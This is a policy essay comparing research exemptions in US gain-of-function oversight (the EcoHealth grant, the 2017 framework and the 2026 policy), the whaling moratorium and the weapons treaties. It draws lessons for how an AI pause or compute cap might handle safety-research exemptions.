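EcoHealth's report on the fifth year, from June 2018 to May 2019, was due on 30 September 2019. NIH did not follow up until July 2021, and EcoHealth submitted the report on 3 August, nearly two years late. One figure in the report appeared to show that a chimera had exceeded the limit. In October 2021 Lawrence Tabak, then NIH's principal deputy director, told Congress that humanised mice infected with a WIV1 chimera had become sicker than mice infected with WIV1 itself. He called the result unexpected. NIH found no sign that EcoHealth had reported the result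 immediately, as the condition required.

EcoHealth disputed this, saying the figure came from the same experiment as one in its fourth-year report, which NIH already had. NIH's experts compared the two and concluded that they more likely than not came from different experiments. If EcoHealth was right, the experiment took place by May 2018, during the award period for which NIH had dropped the condition, and NIH's own staff had overlooked the result. Otherwise, EcoHealth had failed to report a second experiment.

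The laboratory notebooks might have settled the question, but EcoHealth did not have copies. NIH asked for them in November 2021 and again in January 2022 (NIH, 2022). EcoHealth forwarded both requests to the Wuhan institute and got no records back. NIH ended the institute's part of the grant in August 2022. In May 2024, the department suspended EcoHealth and Daszak from federal funding and proposed to bar them for longer.

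The HHS Office of Inspector General had already audited the grant and concluded in January 2023, in *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor* (2023), that NIH had recognised the potential risks but missed opportunities to oversee the work. NIH had given EcoHealth limited guidance on how to comply with the growth condition, and learned of the breach only from the late report. The Wuhan institute had cooperated with EcoHealth's monitoring for several years but stopped after the COVID-19 outbreak.

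EcoHealth told the auditors that its report had not been late and that the experiment did not show enhanced growth. The auditors found that EcoHealth had started the report on NIH's website in July 2019 but had no evidence that it had finished uploading it. They did not assess the science, so their audit cannot show who interpreted the experiment correctly. The audit is better evidence about the oversight, because the missed deadline and NIH's two years of inaction do not depend on how anyone interprets the figure.

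### Whether the work was gain-of-function research

The argument is partly about what "gain of function" means. In its answers to questions about the pause, the government defined it as any modification that gives a biological agent "new or enhanced activity". A chimera that grows ten times as well as its parent fits that definition, whether or not it threatens people. The pause covered a much smaller set of experiments.

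NIH's denials concern the smaller set. In a letter to Senator Charles Grassley, NIH (2021) said it had never approved a grant for gain-of-function research that would have made coronaviruses more transmissible or more lethal for humans. In another letter to Grassley, NIH described the work covered by the pause as "a form of" gain-of-function research, which implies that other forms exist. NIH can also point out that the definition concerned expected results. An official who honestly and reasonably expects a weaker virus has applied the rule correctly even if a stronger one appears.

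Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, thinks NIAID misapplied the rule. In an interview with Kerr (2021), he accused NIH of in effect letting EcoHealth decide whether its own research was covered. He also called the tenfold allowance contrary to policy, and the 2014 text indeed allows no margin for enhancement. Defenders can reply that EcoHealth offered the limit as a precaution against surprises, and that growth in a laboratory is only a rough guide to how a virus would spread. Ebright is harsher about the experiments themselves, recalling in *Richard Ebright's Testimony on the Origins of COVID-19* that speakers at a 2015 international meeting singled out the Wuhan work on bat SARS viruses as the research most likely to trigger a pandemic.

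Kerr reports a further objection. In March 2016 Baric's group found that WIV1 replicated well in cultures of human airway cells, which suggested it could pass directly to people. Three months later Daszak told NIAID that nobody had demonstrated that WIV1 could infect humans. His statement is narrowly defensible, because the experiment used cultured cells and not people. But his letter cited the same paper as evidence that the chimeras would be weaker than SARS. NIAID's decision mentions only that evidence, though the airway-cell result was also relevant.

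The House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Pandemic split along party lines. Its Republican majority (2024) concluded that EcoHealth had used taxpayers' money for risky gain-of-function research. House Republicans had earlier complained, in the *Letter to Dr. Lawrence Tabak* (2022), that NIH approved the mouse experiment without asking how EcoHealth would measure pathogenicity. The subcommittee's Democrats reported that they had seen no evidence that work under the grant, in Wuhan or elsewhere, led to the creation of SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19.

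The origin of COVID-19 is still in dispute, and the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence released more declassified records in June 2026 (ODNI, 2026). Self-assessment failed regardless of the virus's origin, because NIAID asked a grantee to judge its own experiments and learned two years late that one had apparently exceeded the agreed limit.

### How a forecast became the test

NIAID had practical reasons to ask EcoHealth, whose team knew its viruses better than any official did. Stemmy's correction of the biosafety committee shows that he read the reply closely. But NIAID had no separate forecast to compare with EcoHealth's. A scientist who wants to do an experiment will naturally remember the evidence that it is safe more easily, and NIAID's staff were judging a project that their own institute had chosen to fund.

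A rule based on expected results is also hard to apply to research whose results nobody knows yet. The policy did not specify how likely an enhancement had to be before it was "reasonably anticipated", or which virus to use for comparison. EcoHealth's animal plan allowed for about 20 viruses in humanised mice. Suppose that all 20 were chimeras and that each had a 5 per cent chance of proving unexpectedly strong (an invented figure). Officials could truthfully conclude, one virus at a time, that they expected no enhancement. The chance of at least one would still be

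$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64.$$

PauseAI's proposed treaty has a similar test, since it restricts models that developers expect to exceed GPT-4's capabilities. A laboratory would have to forecast a model's capabilities before training it. Even if every forecast were honest, one of many training runs could still produce a model more capable than expected.

The growth limit was meant to catch unexpected results, and the idea was sound because it relied on measurement instead of prediction. But the laboratory doing the experiment also took the measurement. The Wuhan scientists had to warn Daszak, and Daszak had to warn NIAID, before anyone outside the project could act. The only backup was the annual report, and NIH let almost two years pass without it.

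After December 2017, NIH staff could refer a grant to HHS for outside review if the research might produce an enhanced virus capable of causing a pandemic, and their instructions were to err on the side of referring. They decided that EcoHealth's experiments were not reasonably expected to produce such a virus, so the outside reviewers never considered the grant.

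## The gain-of-function review rules since 2017

In December 2017, HHS adopted the "potential pandemic pathogen care and oversight" (P3CO) framework. The outside reviewers who worked under it never saw EcoHealth's grant. NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) ended the funding pause on 19 December, and scientists could again seek money for gain-of-function experiments if their proposals passed review.

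### How a proposal reached the reviewers

HHS's *Framework for Guiding Funding Decisions about Proposed Research* (2017) covers "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens". A potential pandemic pathogen is one that is likely both to spread widely and uncontrollably among people and to cause serious illness or many deaths. It is "enhanced" if somebody made it more transmissible or more virulent, so a virus found in nature does not count, however dangerous it is.

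A proposal first went through scientific review. Staff at the funding agency, usually part of NIH, then decided whether they could reasonably anticipate that the work would create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen. If so, they had to refer the proposal to HHS, where a group with expertise in fields such as biosafety, law, ethics and vaccine development judged it against eight criteria, including whether the benefits justified the risks, whether the laboratory could respond to an accident, and whether a safer method would answer the same question equally well. Lipsitch and Galvani had argued in 2014 that safer methods often existed, and the framework required applicants to show that no equally effective one existed for their research.

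If a proposal failed any of the criteria, the reviewers recommended against funding it. They could also ask for changes to the experiments or for extra precautions. The funding agency then made the final decision and reported it to HHS and the White House science office.

These criteria are stricter and clearer than anything in the AI treaty drafts, but they applied only to proposals that an agency chose to refer. By then the agency had already judged the proposal scientifically worthwhile and was considering funding it. The framework gave nobody outside the agency the job of reviewing proposals the agency did not refer.

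### The surveillance and vaccine exclusions

The framework did not cover surveillance, including sampling and sequencing, or activity "associated with developing and producing vaccines", such as making strains that grow quickly. This was true even if the work made a pathogen more transmissible or virulent.

The reasons were practical. Manufacturers make most flu vaccine from virus grown in hens' eggs. Viruses taken from patients often grow badly there, so each year laboratories prepare strains that grow better. An official who read "enhancement" literally could have held up the winter's vaccine for a departmental review. Surveillance teams mostly collect and sequence viruses without changing them, and in an outbreak they can't wait months for permission.

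The wording was broader than these reasons required. "Associated with" vaccine development could describe a good deal of virology. For example, a team might breed a virus that escapes the immunity a vaccine produces, to learn whether the vaccine will still work against next year's variants. The team could argue that this is vaccine development without misstating its purpose.

The exclusion also applied to the pathogens that excluded work produced. The framework did not classify them as enhanced, and it required referral only for the creation, transfer or use of enhanced pathogens. On a literal reading, another laboratory could later obtain the same pathogen for a different purpose without departmental review.

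### Three reviews in five years

In the framework's first five years, the HHS group reviewed three projects. Two were bird flu projects run by Kawaoka and Fouchier, whose ferret experiments had started the controversy. The group approved both, and the public learned of the approvals from the press in February 2019. Some government advisers later found the system vague and secretive, according to *NIH gain-of-function regulations are vague and secretive, advisers say*, by U.S. Right to Know, a campaign group critical of such research.

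Three is far fewer than the 21 projects that the 2014 pause had stopped. One explanation is that the narrower 2017 definition covered little work. The 2014 pause had included MERS viruses adapted to mice, but under the 2017 definition a virus had to threaten people with a pandemic, and most mouse-adapted viruses don't. Some scientists may also have stopped proposing experiments that they expected to take months to clear review.

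The other explanation is that agencies did not refer all the proposals they should have. Three reviews would result if three proposals met the definition and agencies referred them all, or if thirty did and agencies referred one in ten. Distinguishing these cases would require checking the proposals that agencies did not refer, and the framework did not provide for that.

EcoHealth's grant, which NIH staff never referred for review, is the best-known evidence of poor referral, but one contested grant can't show how often this happened. The exclusions are even harder to assess, because a proposal that fell under one may have left no written record of any question about it.

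### What the advisory board recommended in 2023

In January 2020, HHS asked NSABB to evaluate the framework. The pandemic interrupted the work, and the board resumed it in February 2022 with new instructions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Improved Oversight of Pathogen Research*. On 27 January 2023, the board unanimously approved 13 recommendations, Zimmer and Mueller (2023) reported in the New York Times.

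The board wanted to end the exclusions for surveillance and vaccine research. It also wanted officials to consider what pathogen an experiment could reasonably be expected to produce, whatever approach the experiment used. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2023) praised both proposals in a letter to the board.

Ending the exclusions would not have banned vaccine research. A fast-growing vaccine strain that poses no pandemic threat does not meet the definition of an enhanced pathogen, so it needs no exclusion. The exclusion made a legal difference only to work that met the definition, which is the work the review was meant to cover. Defenders of the exclusion could still argue that it saved time, because an official can easily recognise vaccine production but needs expert help to decide whether a strain is dangerous.

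The board also proposed widening the definition to include pathogens that spread easily but are less virulent, and those that are very virulent but spread less easily. The 2017 rule covered only pathogens that were both highly transmissible and highly virulent, but the number of deaths depends on infections multiplied by the fatality rate. In an invented example, a virus that infects a billion people and kills one in 200 causes five million deaths, while one that infects 2,000 people and kills half of them causes 1,000. Under the 2017 rule, officials could reasonably have called the first virus only mildly virulent and left it out.

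Some people wanted the board to go further. In one submission published by NSABB (2023), the writers called for legally binding, "exceptionless" regulation of all such research located in or funded by the United States. They accepted that some of the work might help with vaccines, so they wanted independent screening to find the few studies worth the risk.

Many virologists thought the board was already going too far. In a joint commentary that month, more than 150 of them warned that duplicative or cumbersome rules would hold back preparations for the next pandemic. They worried that broad definitions would cover routine work. Virologists regularly change viruses to learn what their genes do, and they often can't predict whether a change will make the virus stronger or weaker. If every such experiment needs a risk assessment, some laboratories will drop the topic, and there will be no record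 of how much research was lost.

### The 2024 policy and the 2025 order

In May 2024 the White House published a policy that combined the review of enhanced pathogens with the separate rules for "dual use" research, meaning legitimate work that somebody could misuse. The policy divided the research that needed review into two categories, and scientists who thought a project might belong in either had to take it to a review committee at their own institution. NIH also planned to require assessments of grants already under way.

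COGR, an association of research universities, complained that the 2024 policy vastly expanded the number of agents, toxins and types of experiment that needed review. On 5 May 2025, the day before the policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, directing officials to replace it. Two days later, NIH's *Implementation Update* dropped the agency's rules for applying the policy, so scientists hardly used the system that NSABB's work had led to.

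The order suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until a new policy was ready, and gave officials 120 days to write one. It also called for a strategy, due within 180 days, on research without federal funding. The 120 days ran out in early September 2025, and *Washington must protect Americans from dangerous biological experiments*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, criticized the missed deadline. The White House approved the replacement policy on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late.

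### What the 2025 order caught

NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025), published on 18 June 2025, set out how the agency would apply the order. NIH would end support for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries of concern or with inadequate oversight, and suspend support for it everywhere else. Scientists and institutions with NIH funding had until 30 June to identify any of their own projects that met the definition.

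NIAID's staff listed projects that might qualify, then assessed which ones were dangerous and shortened the list. OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause* reproduces a statement in which NIH called this assessment inappropriate and said that its principal deputy director, Matthew Memoli, had ordered the staff to submit the full list for a temporary pause. A final decision on each project would come later.

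The pause stopped 40 projects. About half of them concerned tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese feature on the dispute. Critics point out that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable. Some of the other projects were antibody studies with no direct connection to a pathogen.

Tuberculosis research came under the order because one of the listed outcomes is resistance to a useful treatment. A scientist who grows drug-resistant bacteria to learn how resistance arises in patients produces that outcome. Resistance would make an escape worse for patients, but the bacteria are much less dangerous than a pandemic virus.

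Memoli's order avoided the weakness that EcoHealth's case had exposed, because it stopped the institute's staff from clearing projects that their own institute funded. But it assigned no one to replace them. A broad temporary pause can work if a second review follows within weeks, but the outside body that was supposed to make the final decisions did not yet exist, so harmless projects stayed on hold for more than a year.

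### The policy of July 2026

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for research that aims at, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if the research "could result in significant negative societal consequences". The outcomes include making an agent more transmissible, changing which hosts it can infect, and recreating an extinct one, such as the 1918 flu virus. A footnote adds "mirror organisms", hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules.

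All but the last addition come from the 2017 framework, which listed the same seven outcomes as reasons for reviewers to take extra care. The 2017 list covered research that weakens immunity only if it had no "clinical or agricultural justification". The new list omits that phrase, so a medical purpose no longer excludes an experiment from the list. Instead, a footnote instructs officials to weigh the experiment's possible contribution to medical countermeasures against its possible harm. The policy also does not prohibit developing essential medical products.

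| | 2017 framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Work that meets the definition | Fundable if it passed eight criteria | No federal funding |
| Vaccine development and surveillance | Excluded from the definition | No exclusion, but officials weigh medical benefits |
| Who first decides whether the rule applies | The funding agency | The scientist, in writing, with certification by the institution |
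| Who can check a decision that it doesn't apply | Nobody outside the agency | The agency, and a review body that may audit up to 25 per cent of such declarations each year |
| Public information | No duty to publish | A yearly report on the review body's recommendations |

Work that might reach one of the outcomes counts as "potential" dangerous research. It can receive funding only after a single independent review body advises that it falls outside the ban. The applicant has to supply a risk-mitigation plan, including changes that will keep the experiments outside the ban. The body should normally answer within 90 days, or within 30 in an emergency or for national security.

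The policy also covers unexpected results. A scientist whose work may have crossed into the banned category must stop and notify the funding agency within 24 hours. A scientist or institution that fails to recognise and report such a result can lose current grants and be barred from new ones for up to five years. NIH learned of EcoHealth's apparent breach almost two years after the report on it was due.

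The audits make it riskier to misdescribe a project. If the body audited a quarter of the declarations and spotted half of the false ones it audited, it would catch one in eight false declarations. Someone who weighed only the money would then be deterred if the penalty cost more than eight times what the project was worth to them. A five-year ban might well cost that much for a university that depends on federal grants.

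The health department's preparedness office, ASPR, claims in *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* that the policy replaces several complex and subjective policies with "a single, clear standard". According to 虎嗅网, Lipsitch, who has long wanted tighter rules, told reporters that the policy could prove too lax or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins, thinks it is meant to discourage all infectious disease research.

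Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who opposes the flu experiments, welcomed the policy in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (Wain-Hobson, 2026). He praised its case-by-case review of grey areas, because no list can anticipate everything biologists will try. Lipsitch worries about the same feature. The ban depends on a forecast of harm to society, and two competent reviewers could disagree about the same tuberculosis experiment. The policy narrows the forecast a little by defining potential as a "non-trivial likelihood" in the view of relevant experts and excluding results that are possible but highly unlikely.

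The rules were still incomplete in mid-November 2026. Agencies had until about 18 October to set up the review body and until 17 November to publish guidance, although another passage of the policy allows them 180 days, until January 2027. According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the projects flagged in 2025 stay paused until both are in place. The regulatory updates in Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, which run to 16 November, include no NIH guidance on the policy and still list the flagged research as paused.

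### What carries over to AI

Advocates of an AI pause have already borrowed from the Asilomar conference and nuclear law. The gain-of-function review rules since 2017 are a closer match for a safety exemption, because officials had to decide which dangerous experiments were worth doing for the protection they might provide.

The vaccine exclusion resembles the safety exemption in Anthropic's 14-day wait. In both cases, a true statement of purpose is enough to qualify, and the results of the work can then be used elsewhere. If a compute cap excluded "models trained for safety evaluation" as the 2017 framework excluded vaccine strains, a company could train a very capable model to test its monitoring methods, and the model would stay outside the cap even when another team used it. NSABB's approach would be to judge the model by what it can do.

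An AI company that classifies its own training runs is in a similar position to a funder that refers projects for review, but its conflict of interest is worse because it hopes to sell the work. The 2026 policy offers a partial remedy. A company could file a short declaration for every large job it considered exempt, and an outside body could audit a random sample. Most of the company's work would stay private, but the auditors would still see some of what it had decided not to submit.

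Because of the HHS group's secrecy, outsiders could not tell whether three reviews was a reassuring number. AI companies have stronger reasons to keep reviews secret, as Anthropic's redactions of METR's findings showed. A yearly count of requests, approvals and refusals would reveal little about methods, but critics of the 2017 framework would have learned a lot from one.

Other parts of the biological system would not work for AI. Its main sanction is the loss of federal money, and private companies pay for most frontier AI development. Even in biology, federal policy generally does not cover privately funded research, apart from a programme that controls certain dangerous agents, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). The 2026 policy requires universities that take federal money to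 report privately funded work of this kind, but its drafters acknowledge that stopping such work everywhere would take a new law. An AI pause would need a law, or the companies' consent, from the start.

The products also spread differently. A laboratory can keep a virus in a locked freezer, and rebuilding one from its published sequence takes skill and equipment. Anyone with a copy of a model's parameters and enough chips can run the model immediately. But an escaped virus can spread through a population without anyone's help, which today's models mostly can't do. Containment therefore has to prevent the copying of models and infection by viruses, and a 24-hour reporting rule would often be too slow for stolen parameters.

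The policy restricts computational research less than laboratory work. The ban does not cover purely computational research, including the use of software to design new biological agents, unless it involves a country, institution or person of concern. It applies once somebody proposes to make the agent. AI systems have no such later step to regulate, because the finished computation is already the product. The White House science office is to convene a group to monitor developments where biology and AI meet.

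AI regulators have one advantage over NIH. An experiment on a virus doesn't require an unusual amount of any resource, so officials depend on scientists to declare it. Inspectors can measure the compute used in a large training run without asking what the run is for, so every run above a threshold could go to review without an official deciding whether to refer it. Regulators would still depend on researchers to declare small experiments, including small runs in which AI agents search for better training methods.

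## Research exemptions in the whaling moratorium and the weapons treaties

American officials could refuse a virologist's grant, but treaties often give no one similar power over governments. When a treaty bans an activity except for research, the government that wants to do the research usually decides whether its own project qualifies. Governments have faced this problem with whaling, biological weapons, chemical weapons and nuclear explosions, and settled on a different rule each time.

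### Article VIII and Japan's research catch

The 1946 whaling convention created the International Whaling Commission (IWC), which sets catch limits for its member states. Article VIII of the convention, quoted in the International Court of Justice's *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), lets any member government license its nationals to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research". The government sets whatever limits and conditions it "thinks fit", and the rest of the convention does not apply to whales killed this way. The IWC's Scientific Committee reviews each research plan in advance but can only comment on it. Whalers may process and sell the meat.

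In 1982 the International Whaling Commission (IWC) adopted a moratorium that cut commercial catch limits to zero from the 1985/86 season. Japan objected, which freed it from the ban under the convention's rules, but withdrew the objection under American pressure. Its fleet killed 1,941 minke whales in its last commercial season in the Antarctic, according to the IWC's *Total catches*. The next season it killed 273 there under research permits.

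Japan ran six research programmes between 1987 and 2019. The targets in this table come from the Institute of Cetacean Research, the foundation that held the permits for the Antarctic hunts the court considered. The totals are sums of the catches in the IWC's records.

| Programme | Waters | Seasons | Highest yearly target | Whales killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JARPA | Antarctic | 1987/88 to 2004/05 | 440 | 6,816 |
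| JARPA II | Antarctic | 2005/06 to 2013/14 | 1,035 | 3,911 |
| NEWREP-A | Antarctic | 2015/16 to 2018/19 | 333 | 1,337 |
| JARPN | North Pacific | 1994 to 1999 | 100 | 499 |
| JARPN II | North Pacific | 2000 to 2016 | 380 | 4,426 |
| NEWREP-NP | North Pacific | 2017 to 2019 | 304 | 648 |

Japan has killed about 17,600 whales under research permits since the moratorium began, 95 per cent of the worldwide total. In the 31 years before the moratorium, it killed 840 whales for research, according to the campaign group WWF's *IWC 61 Whaling Facts/Figures*. The yearly average rose from 27 to about 550 once research was the only legal reason to hunt. Even so, the moratorium greatly reduced Japan's catch. Its largest Antarctic research catch, 866 whales in 2005/06, was less than half its last commercial catch there.

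Japan was open about the purpose of its research whaling. The Institute of Cetacean Research writes that a major focus was gathering information to prepare for future commercial whaling. Mongabay's *Japan resumes commercial whale hunting* (2019) reports that the meat was sold in Japanese markets.

### The court's test

Australia sued Japan over JARPA II in 2010, and New Zealand intervened. In its judgment of 31 March 2014, the court asked first whether the programme involved scientific research, and then whether its design and implementation were reasonable in relation to its stated aims.

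The judges declined to define scientific research. Australia had proposed four criteria, including peer review and the use of lethal methods only where nothing else would work, but the court thought these described good research, which Article VIII did not require. The judges also did not rule on whether Japan's aims were worth pursuing, and they set aside the private motives of officials. Even if someone in the fisheries ministry wanted to keep the fleet employed, the programme could still qualify, provided the research alone justified the number of whales killed. By the same reasoning, Japan could sell the meat but could not kill extra whales to pay for the research.

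JARPA II failed the second part of the test. Its yearly target of about 850 minke whales was double that of its predecessor, JARPA, although the two programmes had much the same objectives. Japan launched JARPA II without waiting for the Scientific Committee's final review of JARPA. By Japan's own calculations, the samples of 50 fin and 50 humpback whales were too small to give the information it wanted. The court found no evidence that Japan had studied whether it could replace some of the killing with methods such as biopsies and satellite tags.

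The catches were further evidence. The fleet killed no humpbacks, and in 2012/13 it took only 103 minke whales. Japan maintained that it could still get meaningful results but never lowered its targets, which suggested to the judges that the targets had been set too high. After killing about 3,600 minke whales, Japan could point to two peer-reviewed papers, neither of which concerned the programme's objectives.

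Some of the dispute turned on choices that look purely technical. Suppose scientists measure blubber thickness in a sample of whales every year for $T$ years and fit a straight line to see whether it is changing. To reach a given precision, the yearly sample $n$ has to satisfy

$$n \propto \frac{1}{T(T^2-1)}.$$

For $T=12$ the denominator is 1,716, and for $T=6$ it is 210. A six-year study therefore needs about eight times as many whales a year as a twelve-year study, and about four times as many in total. This is a simplified model, not Japan's own calculation. Japan chose six years for minke whales and twelve for the other two species, and did not explain how that suited a programme meant to study competition among all three. It knew about the trade-off, because it had cut JARPA's planned sample from 825 to 300 and extended the research period.

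The court held, by twelve votes to four, that JARPA II was not "for purposes of scientific research" and ordered Japan to revoke the permits. It also held, by thirteen to three, that Japan had met its duty to submit the plan for scientific review, even though the whaling broke the moratorium.

An AI regulator could ask the court's second question. If the researchers who want to plant a hidden goal in a model need $3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP but apply for ten times as much, an official could refuse the excess without doubting their sincerity. The official would need to understand the experiment well enough to know how much compute it requires, and might have to hire experts, as both sides did in the whaling case.

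### The dissents and Japan's case

Judge Hisashi Owada argued that the convention was meant to keep whaling viable as well as to conserve whales, and that its members had never agreed to a permanent ban. On his reading a state that licensed research was doing a job for the whole system, by collecting the data the IWC needed to review the moratorium. He thought judges unqualified to assess the design of a scientific programme, and that Australia should have had to prove the programme unreasonable. Judge Ronny Abraham objected that nobody can find a programme to be outside the exemption without implying bad faith, which a court should not presume. Judge Mohamed Bennouna pointed out that the moratorium concerns commercial whaling, and the court had never shown that JARPA II was run for profit. (The majority's answer was that whaling which is neither research nor aboriginal subsistence hunting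 must fall under the ban, or there would be a category that no rule covered.)

Owada's argument about the burden of proof is the most serious for anyone designing an exemption. If the challenger has to prove that a programme is unreasonable, and only the state running it knows how it chose its numbers, challengers will nearly always lose. The majority in effect asked Japan to explain its numbers, and Japan could not do so convincingly. Under that approach, though, a state with an honest programme but poor records might also lose.

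Japan also had a scientific case. The court accepted that researchers could not get some of the data without killing whales, and Owada cited a statement by the Scientific Committee's chair that JARPA II had supplied useful information on minke whales. But the IWC's formula for safe catch limits, according to the Institute of Cetacean Research, uses estimates of how many whales there are and records of how many people have killed. Researchers can get both without killing whales. Data such as the age at which whales mature are used elsewhere, in simulations of what happens when separate populations mix, and reducing the uncertainty there can justify higher catches. So the lethal research was useful, but mostly to people who intended to hunt whales.

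### What Japan did next

The narrow ruling did not affect the North Pacific hunt or rule out new permits that met the convention's requirements, as Payne (2014) noted a week later in *Australia v. Japan*. Japan caught no whales in the Antarctic in 2014/15, then returned with a new programme that targeted 333 minke whales a year and no other species. The BBC's *Japanese whale hunters kill 122 pregnant minke* reports that Japan's plan called it "scientifically imperative" to collect and analyse animals.

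In October 2015 Japan changed the declaration by which it accepts the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, so that it excluded disputes over research on the living resources of the sea. Nobody could then bring a second case by Australia's route. The IWC rejected Japan's new programme that year and voted in 2016 for a standing committee on research permits, with the applicant only as an observer. A campaigner quoted in The Maritime Executive's *Whaling Commission Wants Control of Scientific Permits* doubted that the vote would change much, since the commission "doesn't have any teeth". Under Article VIII, each government could still issue its own permits.

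In 2018 the IWC voted down a Japanese proposal to bring back commercial whaling, and Japan then left. Its withdrawal took effect on 30 June 2019, and it began commercial whaling in its own waters only the next month, according to the Fisheries Agency of Japan's *Japan’s continued cooperation with the IWC after its withdrawal from the ICRW*. Japan still studies Antarctic whales, but without killing any.

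Japan's catch roughly halved after it left the convention. Its fleet killed 640 whales in 2018 and the Antarctic season that followed, all in the name of research, and 307 in 2020, all commercially. The limit for sei whales fell further, from 134 a year under the last North Pacific research programme to 25 when Japan calculated a commercial limit with the IWC's method. The commercial limit covers a smaller area, so the figures are not strictly comparable. Still, research permits required no such calculation, so Japan could kill more whales for science than it considered sustainable to hunt commercially.

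Arguably, Article VIII kept Japan in the convention for three decades after the moratorium by allowing it to keep whaling, and the pressure of 2014 to 2018 drove it out. On this view, a strict exemption drives members away. But Japan's departure also ended its Antarctic hunt, as Australia had wanted. Japan's catch has since crept up, with a limit of 412 whales in 2026, according to WAMC's *Iceland may stop whaling* (2026). The moratorium has survived. In autumn 2026, on the last day of the IWC's meeting, a group of Caribbean and Pacific states withdrew a resolution to reopen commercial whaling, according to Kessler's *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* (2026).

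### Biological weapons: neither quantities nor inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids states to develop, produce or keep germs and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. Its drafters had reason to judge germs by purpose instead of banning a fixed list. Making a vaccine usually requires growing the germ it protects against, so a list would have stopped useful medicine, and it would not have covered new germs.

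However, the convention sets no figure for a justified quantity, and it created no inspectorate. The treaty does not require states to declare their laboratories. Since 1986 they have promised each other yearly reports, but many never send them. A state that suspects another of cheating may complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union, one of the three governments that kept the treaty's official text, greatly expanded its biological weapons programme at about the time it joined. Much of the new work went to Biopreparat, founded in 1973–74, which was officially part of the civilian biotechnology industry and did make vaccines and medicines. Its institutes also worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox for the Ministry of Defence. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas's *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012) describes two layers of cover,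 each based on a purpose the convention allowed. Outsiders were told that the institutes served medicine and agriculture, and people who learned of secret work there were told that it was for defence against biological attack.

The first strong evidence came from an accident in April 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and several Western scientists found that plausible. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, could not take a team to the city until 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed. The team worked out where the victims had been in April 1979 and found that most had been in a narrow band downwind of the plant.

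Defectors supplied most of the rest. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, reached Britain in 1989. His account led American and British officials to visit four of the organisation's sites in January 1991, where their hosts kept some rooms closed and explained everything as vaccine research. The visitors left suspicious but without proof, since the same fermenter can grow a vaccine strain one month and a weapon the next. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, emigrated in 1992 and later wrote that one factory, in Kazakhstan, could have made 300 tonnes of anthrax in a wartime production run. No vaccine programme needs that much capacity. If the convention had required states to declare and justify their capacity, the excess itself would have been evidence, as Japan's sample sizes were.

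From 1995 to 2001, negotiators worked on a protocol that would have added declarations and site visits to the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected it, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of drug companies and biodefence laboratories. In September 2001 the New York Times reported that American agencies had built a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet, and a small germ factory from commercial parts, to understand the threat. Officials considered this work protective and therefore legal, while some arms-control experts thought that building a bomblet went too far. The treaty had no agreed test for protective work and no outside body to judge it, so neither side could settle the dispute.

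### Chemical weapons: a tonne and a declared laboratory

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, also begins with a test of purpose. It treats a toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner intends it for permitted uses and holds types and quantities consistent with them. The convention adds numerical limits for the most dangerous chemicals, which it lists in Schedule 1. These include sarin, VX and mustard gas, which have few civilian uses.

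A state may hold Schedule 1 chemicals only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, for example to test gas masks and antidotes. It may never hold more than one tonne in total or acquire more than one tonne in a year. Most production must take place at one "single small-scale facility" that the government has approved and declared.

| Where | Permitted purposes | Yearly limit |
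|---|---|---|
| The single small-scale facility | All four | Within the national tonne |
| One other declared facility | Protective | 10 kg |
| Other declared facilities | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | 10 kg each |
| Laboratories that need no declaration | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | Under 100 g each |

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets laboratories make less than 100 grams a year of its most tightly controlled chemicals without declaring it, but never for protective work. Protection is the purpose most people would sympathise with, but the laboratories that test gas masks are often military ones, which could most easily move from defence to attack. Draft AI pause proposals tend to do the opposite and apply the lightest rules to work labelled safety research.

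At the single facility, no reactor vessel may hold more than 100 litres, vessels larger than five litres may hold no more than 500 litres in total, and none may be set up for continuous production. A government that wanted to make far more than it declared would have to rebuild the plant. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects the declared facilities and can install monitoring instruments. States may transfer these chemicals only to other members and must notify the OPCW 30 days ahead, with a small exception for a toxin used in medicine.

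The one tonne of agents such as sarin that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows each member is still dangerous. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo killed more than a dozen people on the Tokyo underground with a few kilograms of impure sarin. But the limit is meant to prevent a military stockpile, and one tonne is small compared with the roughly 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons that members declared, the last of which the United States destroyed in 2023.

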